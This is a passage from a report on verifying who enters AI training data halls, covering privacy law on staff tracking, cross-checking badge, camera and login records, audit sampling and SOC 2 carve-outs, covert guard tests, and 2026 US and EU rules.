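Outside the Red Zones the signals exist, but the operator may not be free to collect them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a record of an identifiable person's location as personal data. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, must collect only what a stated purpose requires, and must delete the data once it is no longer needed. Consent is a weak basis at work, because few employees can freely refuse their employer. Companies therefore often rely on a legitimate interest such as security,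 which they must weigh against their employees' interests. Member states can add their own rules. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor employees.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data that identifies someone unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. Wi-Fi recordings can count as such data, and Todt and colleagues told participants that they were collecting biometric data in this sense. An operator that used sensing only to detect occupancy might stay outside Article 9, but would probably come under it once the system began to recognise staff by their walk.

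Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to many ordinary door readers. Before a company scans a fingerprint or a face, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled, in a case about fingerprint scans of workers at the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan could count as a separate violation. The company estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery, so a site that wrongly scanned 400 people would now face roughly $400,000 to $2 million.

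The act lists fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand and face. It doesn't mention gait, so it might not cover systems that recognise people by their walk.

Workers have reason to object to tracking even when it doesn't use biometrics. A system that records which aisle a technician is in may also reveal how long she spends in the toilet and which colleagues she talks to. US labour law protects employees' right to organise, and an employer that uses location data to monitor organising may break it. Staff also have reason to doubt a promise that presence data will be used only for security, since employers already use badge records to check attendance.

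A further objection to Wi-Fi sensing is that people can't see it happening. Todt and colleagues treat it as an attack on privacy, although other researchers have often called it privacy-preserving. Their institute publicised their call for safeguards in the 802.11bf amendment (KIT, 2025), but the amendment had already been published when they presented the paper that October.

The later 802.11bi amendment, published in October 2026, offers a partial remedy. The task group's *IEEE P802.11-TASK GROUP BI (EPP) MEETING UPDATE* (IEEE 802.11 Working Group) says that users and regulators were concerned about information such as people's locations and movements. *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) drafts an optional protected form of the messages that carry beamforming reports. *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025)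 lists encryption of these reports among the draft amendment's features. If both the network and the device used it, encryption would stop a stranger in the corridor from reading the reports, but not an employer, whose own access point has to decrypt them to aim its signal.

An operator can answer some of these objections by collecting less data. It can hand out tags at the door of the data hall and take them back when people leave, so the tags record nothing in the canteen. It can store a fingerprint template on the employee's own card instead of in a central database, and set a sensing system to report only whether a room is occupied. It can also restrict searches to a few investigators with a stated incident, log every search, and forbid managers to use the data for attendance or performance. That last rule also helps the verifier because it removes one reason for lending badges and tags.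 NIST's guidance in the SL5 draft advises involving lawyers and the senior privacy official in any insider-threat programme.

Deleting the data early protects staff, but investigators may need old records, as they did in the Ding case. One compromise is to delete detailed movement records after a few weeks, unless someone has reported an incident, and keep only entry and exit records for longer.

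## Comparing the records with one another

Comparing camera and badge records often reveals more than studying either one more closely, because a camera can catch a tailgater who never used a badge, and a badge record can name someone whose face the camera missed. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one under which an organisation compares its computer audit records with its physical access records, for example to check that a person was on site when their account logged in. According to Open Security Architecture, which republishes the catalogue, this control belongs only to the high baseline, the strictest of NIST's standard sets. An operator that follows a lower baseline may never make the comparison.

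### From separate logs to one timeline

The investigator chooses a room and a period, then copies every record that covers them before any system overwrites it.

The next step is to check the clocks, because door controllers, camera recorders and servers each keep their own time, and a difference of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of two events. A simple test is to have someone present a card in view of the camera and log in at a nearby machine while the investigator notes the time from a reliable clock. This measures the current error, but a clock that drifts may have had a different error on the night in question. To estimate that, the investigator can compare the times two systems recorded for the same event, such as a door opening, near the start and end of the shift. Time zones can also cause confusion, because servers often record universal time and cameras local time,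 and an hour of local time repeats when clocks go back in autumn.

The investigator then builds a table that links each card, account, device and enrolled face to a person, with start and end dates for each link. One person may have a spare card and three accounts, and several people may share an administrator account. Labeling that account as shared is safer than assigning it to the most likely user, because a wrong guess creates false contradictions later.

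With this table, the investigator can merge the events into one timeline per person and one per room. A person's timeline shows impossible journeys, such as passing through two doors 200 metres apart within five seconds, and a room's timeline shows who was there together. Repeated records of the same act also need merging. *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models* (Cheh, 2019), a University of Illinois dissertation about a railway station in Singapore, treated taps of the same card at one door within 20 seconds as a single tap. Each timeline entry should refer to the original record so that someone else can redo the work.

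Last, the investigator lists the contradictions. Two records contradict each other only if one should have captured what the other shows. For example, a login with no matching door record is not a contradiction if the door controller was offline at the time.

### Contradictions and their innocent explanations

| What the records show | Innocent explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A login at a machine in the hall, but no entry by the account's owner | She followed a colleague in; she logged in remotely and the server recorded it as local | Footage of the door; the management controller's log |
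| An entry during a remote session from another city | She left the session open, or a program was running in it | Whether anyone was typing at the time; the face at the door |
| An entry with no work order | An urgent repair; an order that someone wrote later or filed under the wrong room | Fault alarms from that hour |
| An escorted visitor whose escort has left | A colleague took over without logging it | Footage; what the colleague remembers |
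| One person alone under a two-person rule | The partner came in on the same card | Footage of both people |
| An exit with no entry | The person came in behind someone else | Entries by other people shortly before |

Footage of another employee scanning Linwei Ding's badge contradicted the log that showed him at work. An exit with no recorded entry can be just as useful. *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) describes a test at the University of Oslo in which a man playing the attacker and a colleague entered a building late one evening on the colleague's card. The attacker went into a third colleague's office and planned to leave on the same card, but its owner had already gone. He had to use his own card to get out, so the log showed him leaving but not entering.

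Most contradictions will have more ordinary causes. At one station, Cheh looked for people who tapped at an inner door without having tapped at the outer door they must have passed. She found 3,999 cases in 17 months, about eight a day, and 201 of the 781 card users had done it at least once. Much of the tailgating she uncovered involved visitors who needed an escort to do their jobs. An operator with that many contradictions can't investigate each one, so it has to change staff habits before a list of them becomes useful.

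### One night in Hall A

Suppose a camera outside Hall A continuously recorded the hall's only door on the night the disk disappeared. Guards searched the hall at 01:00 and found nobody, and neither the footage nor the door log shows anyone entering before 01:50. The site's rules require two authorised people in the hall whenever it is occupied.

The camera's clock runs three minutes slow. On the raw footage, a contractor therefore seems to go in nearly three minutes before the reader refused his card. After the investigator corrects the clock, the records fit together:

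| Time | Door log | Footage | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | Reader accepts card 4417; door opens | The technician goes in alone | Her work order is for rack 14 |
| 01:57 | Reader refuses card 2093; door opens from inside | A cooling contractor goes in | His work order is for the chiller room |
| 02:04 | Reader accepts card 3120; door stays shut | A network engineer answers his phone and walks away | His account has had a connection from another city since 20:00 |
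| 02:08 | | | His account makes a "local" login to a server in the hall |
| 02:10 | | | Rack 22 reports that a disk is gone |
| 02:21 | Door opens from inside and stays open | The technician leaves with a trolley; the contractor holds the door and stays behind | |
| 02:48 | Alarm: door forced open | A guard opens the door; the contractor leaves | The guard had signed for a key |
| 03:05 | Controller offline for 14 minutes | Nobody passes | |

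The footage shows that the network engineer never entered the hall, although the door log and the login log together suggest that he did. The card reader accepted his card at 02:04, and his account logged in at 02:08. The management controller's log gives the network address of his desk, where he had gone to do the job remotely. The connection from another city came from a home computer that he had left logged in. If the footage had shown a stranger holding his card, the same records would have suggested that the card or the account had been stolen.

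The contractor has no recorded entry, no work order for the hall and, after 02:21, no escort. But the cooling system had raised a temperature alarm for the hall at 01:41, so he may have had a good reason to go in before anyone wrote an order. Either way, the site broke its two-person rule, because the technician was alone for seven minutes and the contractor, who had no authorisation, was alone for 27.

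At 02:10 the technician and the contractor were both in the hall. The search and the unbroken footage also give the verifier good evidence that nobody else was. The door log alone would have suggested that the engineer was there instead of the contractor.

It remains unclear who took the disk. The console at rack 14 recorded typing under the technician's account from 02:09 to 02:11, and rack 22 is in another aisle. This suggests that the contractor took the disk, unless he was the one using the technician's account.

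### Estimating what both records missed

Two imperfect records can also provide an estimate of how many entries neither of them caught. Let *B* be the number of entries in the badge log, *C* the number on camera, *M* the number in both, and *N* the true total. Suppose the badge system is as likely to record an entry that the camera caught as any other entry. Its share of the camera's entries is then about the same as its share of all entries:

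*M* / *C* = *B* / *N*, so *N* = *B* × *C* / *M*

If badges record 180 entries, cameras record 190, and 171 appear in both, the badge system caught 90 percent of the entries on camera (171 of 190). If it also caught 90 percent of all entries, the total is 180 × 190 / 171 = 200. The two systems together recorded 180 + 190 − 171 = 199 entries, so both missed one. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many in the next catch are already marked.

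Even when its assumption holds, the estimate in this example has a standard error of about one entry, so the figures are compatible with no missed entries, or with two or three. The method measures how good the records are over many entries, but it can't prove that nobody slipped in on a particular night.

The larger problem is that the two systems often miss the same people. Let *b* and *c* be the shares of entries that the badges and cameras record. If they worked independently, both would record a share *bc*. If they tend to catch and miss the same people, the overlap is larger by some amount *d*, so *M* = *N*(*bc* + *d*), and the formula gives

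estimate = *N* × *bc* / (*bc* + *d*)

This is less than *N* whenever *d* is positive. As an extreme case, suppose one administrator runs both systems and deletes the same ten entries from each. The true total is 210, but the investigator still finds 180, 190 and 171, and estimates 200. The estimate would be the same if the administrator had deleted a hundred.

The estimate can be too low even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose 100 people enter through the main door and 100 through the loading dock, and each of the two systems records 99 people at the main door but only 50 at the dock. If the systems work independently at each door, about 98 people appear in both records at the main door and 25 at the dock. The combined estimate is 149 × 149 / 123, or about 180, which is 20 too low. Separate estimates for the two doors give 100 each, so it is worth splitting the data by door, shift and type of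 visitor before applying the formula.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the clocks disagree and the investigator recognises only 160 of the 171 shared entries, the estimate rises from 200 to about 214.

### Which records can corroborate each other

A verifier can judge whether two records are independent enough by asking what single fault, person or act would spoil both. The most worrying possibility is an administrator with wide permissions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-world Cases of Insider Threat* (2017) describes a contractor working as a systems administrator for a government agency who stole data from classified and unclassified systems and disabled networking on some machines to hide the theft. If such a person controls two systems, logs from both offer little more assurance than logs from one.

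| Pair of records | What could spoil both | How well they corroborate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Badge record and door sensor | A failure of the controller they share | Poorly |
| Badge record and footage | One administrator, a power failure, or a site-wide network fault | Well, if different people run the two systems |
| Badge record and phone on the Wi-Fi | A colleague carrying both the card and the phone | Poorly, on who was there |
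| Badge record and login at a machine | A colleague with the card and the password; a false identity in a shared staff directory | Fairly well, if the login really was local |
| Badge record and sign-in book | A visitor who ignores both | Fairly well for honest visitors, poorly for intruders |
| Footage and a server's record of a missing disk | A power failure or bad clocks | Well: one shows who was there, the other when the disk disappeared |
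| Guard's patrol notes and footage | A guard who writes the notes and controls the recorder | Well only if someone else controls the footage |

Cheh's data show that a sign-in book and a door log can differ widely. In 36 of 80 visits to a server room, visitors signed the book but did not appear in the card log. About 60 percent of the recorded accesses to the room had no matching visit in the book. The book had no entries on 5 of the 33 days with scheduled maintenance.

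Comparing the records still revealed more tailgating at the server room. A running count of card entries and exits identified 20 cases, and adding the number of people in the book raised this to 42. Cheh also suggests checking logins at a room's terminals against card taps, which could catch someone who used a computer without tapping a card or signing the book.

### Searching access logs for unusual behaviour

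Few people read door logs unless something has gone wrong. *Security Log Analysis with Explainable Machine Learning*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, says this is because the logs are large and hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore tried to train software to recognize how people normally move and flag unusual movements.

Cheh tested this on 141,357 real card taps by 590 people at the Singapore station, which has 62 rooms. Her software used each person's past taps to estimate how likely they were to go from one room to another, and it flagged taps that didn't fit. One version used only the order of the rooms, while another also used the corridors and stairs between them. For comparison, she tried a simple rule that flagged any space the person had not visited before. She simulated attacks by inserting taps along the shortest route to a randomly chosen room.

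| Method | Ordinary taps wrongly flagged | Malicious taps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any new space | 3% | 35% |
| Learn the order of rooms | 9% | 28% |
| Learn the rooms and the route | 13% | 20% |

At a data hall with 600 entries a day, a 13 percent false alarm rate means 78 false alarms a day, several times the load from the tailgating detector in the earlier example. The simple rule takes much less work to run, but it misses every intruder who stays in rooms that the card's owner has already visited. The other methods can catch some of those intruders, and they improve as a route gets longer. On simulated routes of four taps, the version that learned routes missed 32 percent of first taps but only 2 percent of fourth taps. That improvement may not help with someone who walks straight into a data hall from the corridor, because they may tap only once.

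The software worked best for the 29 percent of users with regular movements, who made 63 percent of the taps. It did worse with maintenance staff, who go wherever something has broken. When Cheh added records of equipment failures in four rooms, the false alarm rate for some of these people fell by an average of 45 percentage points. A training site, where hardware fails daily, would probably need to link the software to its fault reports in the same way. The software also needed about 37 days of a person's activity to keep their false alarm rate below 40 percent, but a visiting engineer may never be on site that long.

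Poh, Lee and colleagues, in *Physical Access Log Analysis*, looked for real anomalies in the offices of a company with more than 5,000 employees, over 300 doors and about 27,000 accesses on a weekday. Their software grouped people by job and door use, then ranked them by how much they differed from their group. One card near the top of the ranking was a temporary pass that several visitors had shared, and it opened a highly restricted area. Another belonged to an employee who came in on days when he had no duties. These findings were useful, but the researchers report no detection or false alarm rates and do not claim to have caught an attacker.

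Poh and colleagues also use fixed rules, such as flagging a tap by someone who has been dismissed, or a tap between 11 pm and 6 am by someone who isn't on the duty roster. These rules compare one record with another and need no machine learning, so an operator could start with them. The researchers acknowledge that their clustering method can't detect insiders who work together while each behaves normally.

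Newer studies of insider threats use computer logs, but some of their ideas could apply to door records. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) simulates a company in which some suspicious logins are not followed by the usual messages or other work, so a detector has to notice their absence. A verifier could likewise look for entries to a data hall with no login, repair or work order afterwards. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) uses the synthetic CERT dataset and finds that the choice of time window affects what a detector can pick up, because logs consist of long quiet periods and short bursts of activity. Door records are even sparser for someone who enters a hall only twice a month.

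*Facade* (2024) reduces false alarms by filtering out similar events from different people, on the assumption that they are probably harmless. In a data hall, this filtering could prevent dozens of alarms when a whole team responds to a fault, but it could also hide two custodians working together.

Real attacks for testing such tools are scarce. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues note that researchers have rarely demonstrated insider-detection tools on real cases and have relied mainly on synthetic data. Alajramy (2025) faced the same shortage in *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Access and Usage Control for Smart Home Environments*, which describes a system that scores access requests in homes. Published detection rates therefore mostly measure performance on attacks that researchers invented, and a theft by an insider from a room where she works every day may look nothing like them. On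 the night in Hall A, the technician had a work order and used her own card at her usual door, while the reader refused the contractor's only tap.

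## Auditing and testing the facility

The investigation of the missing disk covered one night, but an auditor must assess a whole year, usually in a few weeks and mostly from records the operator supplies. She can't reconstruct every night, so she checks whether the site's rules make sense and then tests a sample of cases to see whether staff followed them.

### What an auditor does on site

The auditor first reads the access policy, the guards' instructions and the contracts with firms that send people into the building, looking for situations they don't cover. For example, she checks who can approve a visit if a chip vendor's engineer arrives at three on a Sunday morning, and whether that person answers the phone.

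Next, the auditor walks the site with a floor plan and compares every door she finds with the access system's list. A door missing from the system produces no records, so she can't discover it by reviewing the records later. She also watches a shift arrive. People will probably follow the rules more carefully while she is watching, so if she sees anyone tailgate, tailgating is likely to be common.

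Before the auditor samples entries from the door log, she needs to know that the operator has given her all of them. One simple check is to note when she goes through five doors and then look for those entries in the log. If one is missing, either someone has filtered the log or the system isn't recording everything.

Suppose the auditor then picks 25 entries into Hall A at random from the year's log. For each one, she checks who held the card that day, whether that person had permission to enter at the time, and whether the right manager had approved the request for that permission.

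| What she finds | Entries |
|---|---|
| Permission approved before the entry | 21 |
| Permission approved two days after the entry | 1 |
| Visitor's card; reception recorded the name and host | 2 |
| Visitor's card; reception has no record | 1 |

The late approval may have been for an urgent repair. The missing visitor record is worse because nobody can say who went in, so she would check every visitor entry for that month to see whether it was the only lapse.

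This test starts from the log, so it can't find people who never appear in it. She therefore also picks twenty people from footage of the door and looks for each of them in the log. Only this second test would find Brandt, the technician in the earlier example who worked for a month in a hall his card couldn't open.

To check that people who have left no longer have access, the auditor takes their names from payroll and contractors' staff lists, finds out when each card stopped working, and looks for any use after that. Payroll records don't identify people who should lose access but haven't left. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an audit that found the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers there kept active badges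 for months despite disqualifying security notices.

Finally, she tests some doors. With the operator's agreement, someone holds a door open until the alarm should sound, and she times how long a guard takes to arrive. Then she checks that the alarm appears in the log at the right time.

### Good rules and a good year

Auditors call a measure such as "cancel a leaver's card within 24 hours" a control. They check separately whether it would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it and whether people did follow it all year.

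A control can pass a test of its design and fail a test of its operation, or the reverse. If managers review the access list every January, the control works as written, but a contractor who leaves in February may have a working card for eleven months. A rule that cards must be cancelled within 24 hours of a departure is much better designed. However, it may have lapsed for three weeks in August because the only person who could cancel cards was on holiday, and a one-day visit in October would miss that.

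When a company advertises a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes about a service company's controls, the type of report matters. A Type 1 report gives the firm's opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The firm usually tests more cases of a control that runs more often, perhaps two for a quarterly review and 25 to 60 for something that happens many times a day.

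A pass rate also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. Workers at US ports need a federal biometric card to enter secure areas without an escort. Biometric Update's *Audit finds maritime TWIC program weakened by inspection, card reader gaps* describes how the Coast Guard reported 99 percent compliance with the card rules but counted a port as non-compliant only if it had received a formal notice of violation or a civil penalty. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, inspectors recorded 83 violations, 44 percent of which involved people in secure areas with neither a card nor an escort. They also recorded 888 lesser deficiencies, which the 99 percent figure left out. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, concluded that this gave the Coast Guard an incomplete picture.

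Even a Type 2 report describes a period that has ended. In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson similarly criticize audits that rely on "point-in-time snapshots" and call for automated, real-time logging wherever people or programs touch data in an AI data center. The equivalent for doors would be software that checks each day's entries against current permissions and work orders. The auditor could then test whether the software catches planted errors and whether anyone acts on its alerts.

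### What four standards ask for

SOC 2 uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under criterion CC6.4, a company must restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information assets to authorised people. The AICPA adds points to consider, such as removing access that people no longer need, but the company writes its own controls, and accountants test whether it meets them. One company may promise to review its access list every month and another every year, and both can receive a clean report.

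ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, the company assesses its own risks and compares its measures with an annex of 93 controls, 14 of them physical. The physical controls include entry controls for secure areas and continuous monitoring of the premises for unauthorised access. If the company leaves out a control, it has to explain why in a document called the statement of applicability. The auditor looks mainly at whether the company finds its risks, treats them and corrects its failures, so the certificate is better evidence of that process than of how well any particular door is controlled.

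NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls for US federal systems, calls for an approved list of people with access (PE-2), a check of authorisation at the door, entry logs, escorts and an inventory of keys (PE-3), regular review of the logs (PE-6) and visitor records (PE-8). It often leaves the organisation to set the frequency of these tasks. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, lists what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test for each control.

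Under ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on classified rooms, a government accrediting official approves the security plan before construction, has the finished room inspected, and can later withdraw the accreditation. The rules cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, visitors and portable devices. A private company needs a government sponsor to be accredited, so a developer can build its data hall to ICD 705 but can't apply for accreditation on its own. This is one reason the SL5 draft lets companies certify themselves.

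| Standard | Who checks | What the checker produces | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm that the company hires | An opinion, a description of the system, each test and any exceptions | Customers under a confidentiality agreement; a shorter SOC 3 report may be public |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body that the company hires | A certificate with a stated scope, and an audit report | The public sees the certificate; the report stays with the company |
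| SP 800-53 | An assessor, often independent | Findings on each control | The official who authorises the system |
| ICD 705 | A government accrediting official | An accreditation and an inspection file | Government, and the company that runs the room |

The SOC 2 report is usually the most useful of these documents for a customer worried about who enters the data hall, because it lists the tests and their results. But a result of "no exceptions noted" means only that the accountants found no failure in the cases they checked.

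### The carve-out

A developer that rents its data hall can obtain a SOC 2 report that excludes the data center operator's controls. Under this "carve-out method", the report names the operator as a "subservice organization" and lists the controls the developer assumes the operator has in place, such as restricting entry to the hall. The accountants test whether the developer monitors the operator, which may mean checking that someone read the operator's own report once a year.

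The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the developer's report also covers the operator's controls. The accountants test those controls too, and the operator has to give its own written assertion about them. This takes more work and requires the operator's cooperation, so carve-outs are much more common.

The night-shift technician works for the operator, so if the operator's controls are carved out of the developer's report, that report can be clean without anyone having checked her permission, her card or the door she uses. The exclusion appears in the report's description of the system, but a customer who reads only the opinion on the first pages could easily miss it.

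A verifier who finds a carve-out should ask for the operator's report and check whether it covers the same building and months, what exceptions it lists, and what it carves out in turn. For example, the operator may have excluded the firm that supplies its guards. The months often don't match. If the developer's report runs to December and the operator's ends in September, the operator may fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed. The operator's managers write that letter, and no auditor has tested it.

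Two clean audit reports can still miss a failure between the operator and the developer. The operator's report may be based on the assumption that customers promptly report departures, and the developer's on the assumption that the operator cancels leavers' cards. Suppose the developer sends its list of leavers to an address that nobody at the operator reads. The developer's accountants see that it sent every list, and the operator's accountants see that it acted on every request it received. Both reports are accurate, but the leavers' cards still work. To find this failure, someone has to trace a few leavers from the developer's payroll to the operator's door.

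### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *p* of all entries break the rules and an auditor draws *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, she looks for the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Any failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so she can rule it out with 95 percent confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The last column applies the limit to a door with 600 entries a day, or 219,000 a year.

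| Entries sampled, none of them bad | Failure rate she can't rule out | Bad entries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 24,700 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 10,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 2,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 220 |

So finding no violations in 25 entries is compatible with nearly 70 unauthorised entries a day. If she finds one violation, the limit rises to about 18 percent.

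Auditors can work with small samples partly because they also draw on interviews, a walk round the site and the results of other tests. A door controller that rejects one unauthorised card will normally reject them all, so a few trials may be enough if nobody has changed its settings. Small samples are also good at finding controls that people often ignore. If managers skip half of all approvals, a sample of 25 is practically certain to include a skipped one.

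The samples are less likely to catch failures that come in clusters. If the guards left the door of Hall A open for one week in the year, a random sample of 25 entries would miss that week about 62 percent of the time. Drawing two or three entries from every month would catch a failure that lasted a whole month, but could still miss one that lasted a week.

Random sampling is very unlikely to catch a single deliberate intrusion. If one of the 219,000 entries was an intruder's, a sample of 25 would include it about once in 8,800 audits, and a sample of 3,000 about once in 73. For a 95 percent chance of drawing it, the auditor would have to check 95 percent of the log. She would also have to recognise it, and an entry made with a borrowed card would trace to an approved permission. An intruder who tailgated would leave no entry in the log.

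Security audits borrowed random sampling from accounting, where a few small errors in a year's invoices rarely matter, but a single improper entry to a data hall may be a theft. To find such an entry, an auditor has to check the records where it is more likely to appear. She might read every night entry that has no work order, every change an administrator made to the access list, and the first use of any card that had been idle for months. Reading 900 such night entries at two minutes each would take 30 hours. Because she chose these cases for being unusual, she still needs a random sample to estimate how often staff break the rules in general.

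### Unannounced tests

To find out how often guards miss something, somebody has to present them with a known violation and see what happens.

GAO tests security at US federal buildings, where about 13,000 contract guards screen visitors under the Federal Protective Service. In 2024, GAO investigators tried to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

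With so few tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about a third and 70 percent. GAO also cautions that its findings from 14 buildings cannot be generalised. Better evidence comes from the Federal Protective Service, which ran nearly 500 covert tests of its own between 2020 and 2023. Its guards missed the item in about half of those too.

A later GAO investigation, of US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical sites, had worse results. Staff at all 30 sites failed to detect a multi-tool with a prohibited blade. Only two of the buildings had metal detectors, as Government Executive (2026) reports. One was not in use, and officers did not respond when the other went off. At eight of 16 facilities, investigators got into nonpublic spaces such as offices, treatment rooms and a blood draw lab. These sites were not a representative sample either, as Becker's Hospital Review's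 *VA security failed all 30 covert weapons tests* points out. The VA replied that it had independently identified many of the problems in early 2025 and had been working on them since.

The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to data centers. Hospitals are open to strangers, and their staff are used to seeing people who look lost. A data hall is locked and has few visitors, so an unfamiliar face should stand out more. But guards who search people for storage devices are looking for something much smaller than a baton. Data center operators also often hire guards through contractors, as the federal government does, and those guards too may go years without practice in stopping a real intruder.

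The tests do show that an organisation can't infer how well its guards perform from having guards, procedures and a metal detector. An operator that wants to claim its staff challenge strangers should measure how often they do. If it runs 20 tests in a year and staff challenge the tester in 15, its best estimate is 75 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. That estimate is still far more informative than a policy requiring staff to challenge strangers.

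The tests should cover nights and weekends, and the testers should change, because guards learn to recognize them. A senior person who isn't on the guards' shift has to know about each test, so that nobody calls the police or gets hurt. A real attacker might bribe or threaten a guard, or work at the site for two years first. Testers don't do these things, so even a perfect score shows little about those threats.

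Testing is also wasted if the results don't reach anyone who can act on them. GAO had to recommend that the Federal Protective Service use the data from its covert tests to improve its guards' performance. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes classified tests of airport checkpoints by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, who did not include the leaders of TSA, the agency that runs the checkpoints. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told lawmakers that it had already carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026, nearly five months after his report, the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

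An operator has good reason to keep a failed test confidential until it has fixed the weakness. But the site manager has to know the details, and the operator can at least tell customers the number of tests and failures and the date of the repair without revealing how the testers got in.

### The rules in 2026

No US rule requires a private developer to show who has been inside its training facility, and the standards it could adopt voluntarily are poorly suited to this purpose. A February 2026 gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation found that developers and operators can either treat an AI training site like any other data center or improvise their own controls, with no proven basis for having those controls assessed. As an interim step, the foundation recommends the high baseline of SP 800-53, with documented changes where it doesn't fit AI hardware. That baseline includes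 comparing computer records with door records.

The foundation also found that data center standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals unless the site handles classified material. Its analysis assumes that one company owns and occupies the whole building, so it doesn't cover the divided responsibilities that make carve-outs necessary.

NIST is working on its own guidance, but its draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, leaves physical entry to a separate effort. The comment period for the draft closed on 25 September 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the announcement of a workshop in July, lists physical and personnel security among the challenges to discuss. For now, an auditor who wants to know what NIST expects for physical entry to an AI data hall has only the general catalogue.

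The most relevant presidential document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the defence and energy secretaries and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, a deadline that fell in early October. The help the government may offer includes personnel vetting and better physical security for data centers. That help, if it materialises, could ease the doubts about private vetting expressed in the SL5 draft. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that taking part is voluntary.

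NSPM-11 also orders baseline AI security practices, but these are for the national security agencies. It calls for a roadmap that includes computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements", which are also for those agencies. NSPM-12, a memorandum from the same month, covers computer systems that hold classified information or support military and intelligence work, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity*. It would presumably apply to a commercial training site only if the site housed such a system.

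The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an executive order from that June, which sets up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of their development or release.

Data center companies face binding federal rules on other matters. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), another law firm's overview, lists reviews of foreign investment, the Justice Department's data security program, which restricts some data transfers, and export controls, which can apply to chip shipments. A technician entering a room without authorization normally wouldn't bring a company under any of these rules.

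The European Union has gone further. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its security appendix recommends admitting only people who need to be there to data centers and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspecting these places for unauthorized people and devices. These inspections resemble RAND's sweeps for intruders.

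To protect against insider threats, the appendix recommends background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access. The second group could be large, since it may include the operator's technicians as well as the developer's researchers. The appendix also recommends training staff to recognise and report insider threats. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same goals, and the code doesn't specify how often the inspections should happen or what counts as a sufficient background check.

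OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories send their safety and security documents to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets summaries at most. Outsiders may therefore know that a developer has promised to inspect its data halls but never learn what the inspectors found.

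### What the large developers publish

The companies that own their data centers publish the most about physical entry. Microsoft says staff at its Azure sites must request access in advance with a business reason and pass a two-factor check with biometrics. It also says they go through full-body metal screening when entering and leaving the data center floor, and that cameras cover the front and back of every rack. Google describes six layers of protection, from the fence to the destruction of old disks, and has long claimed that fewer than one percent of its employees will ever enter one of its data centers. When it puts servers in someone else's building, it adds its own controls to the landlord's. Amazon's cloud business says it grants access for a limited time and removes it automatically when an employee's record in the personnel system ends.

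Accounting firms examine the cloud businesses of all three companies for SOC 2 reports, and certification bodies assess them against ISO/IEC 27001. These assessments are better evidence than a company's own word, but they cover only the services and sites named in each report. A customer has to check whether those include the hall where a frontier model is being trained.

An audit can also miss what a company's description leaves out. Microsoft's security plan for the US Defense Department, for example, did not mention the engineers in China. Google had clean audit reports on its cloud services in the years around Linwei Ding's thefts. Its auditors may have done nothing wrong, because the entrance to an ordinary office was probably outside their scope, and a random sample was unlikely to include three false badge scans in December 2023.

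OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their buildings, partly because other companies run most of them. Both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which mainly cover the products they sell to businesses. To find out who can enter the data halls, a customer will usually need reports from the AI companies' suppliers, such as Microsoft and Oracle for OpenAI or Amazon and Google for Anthropic.

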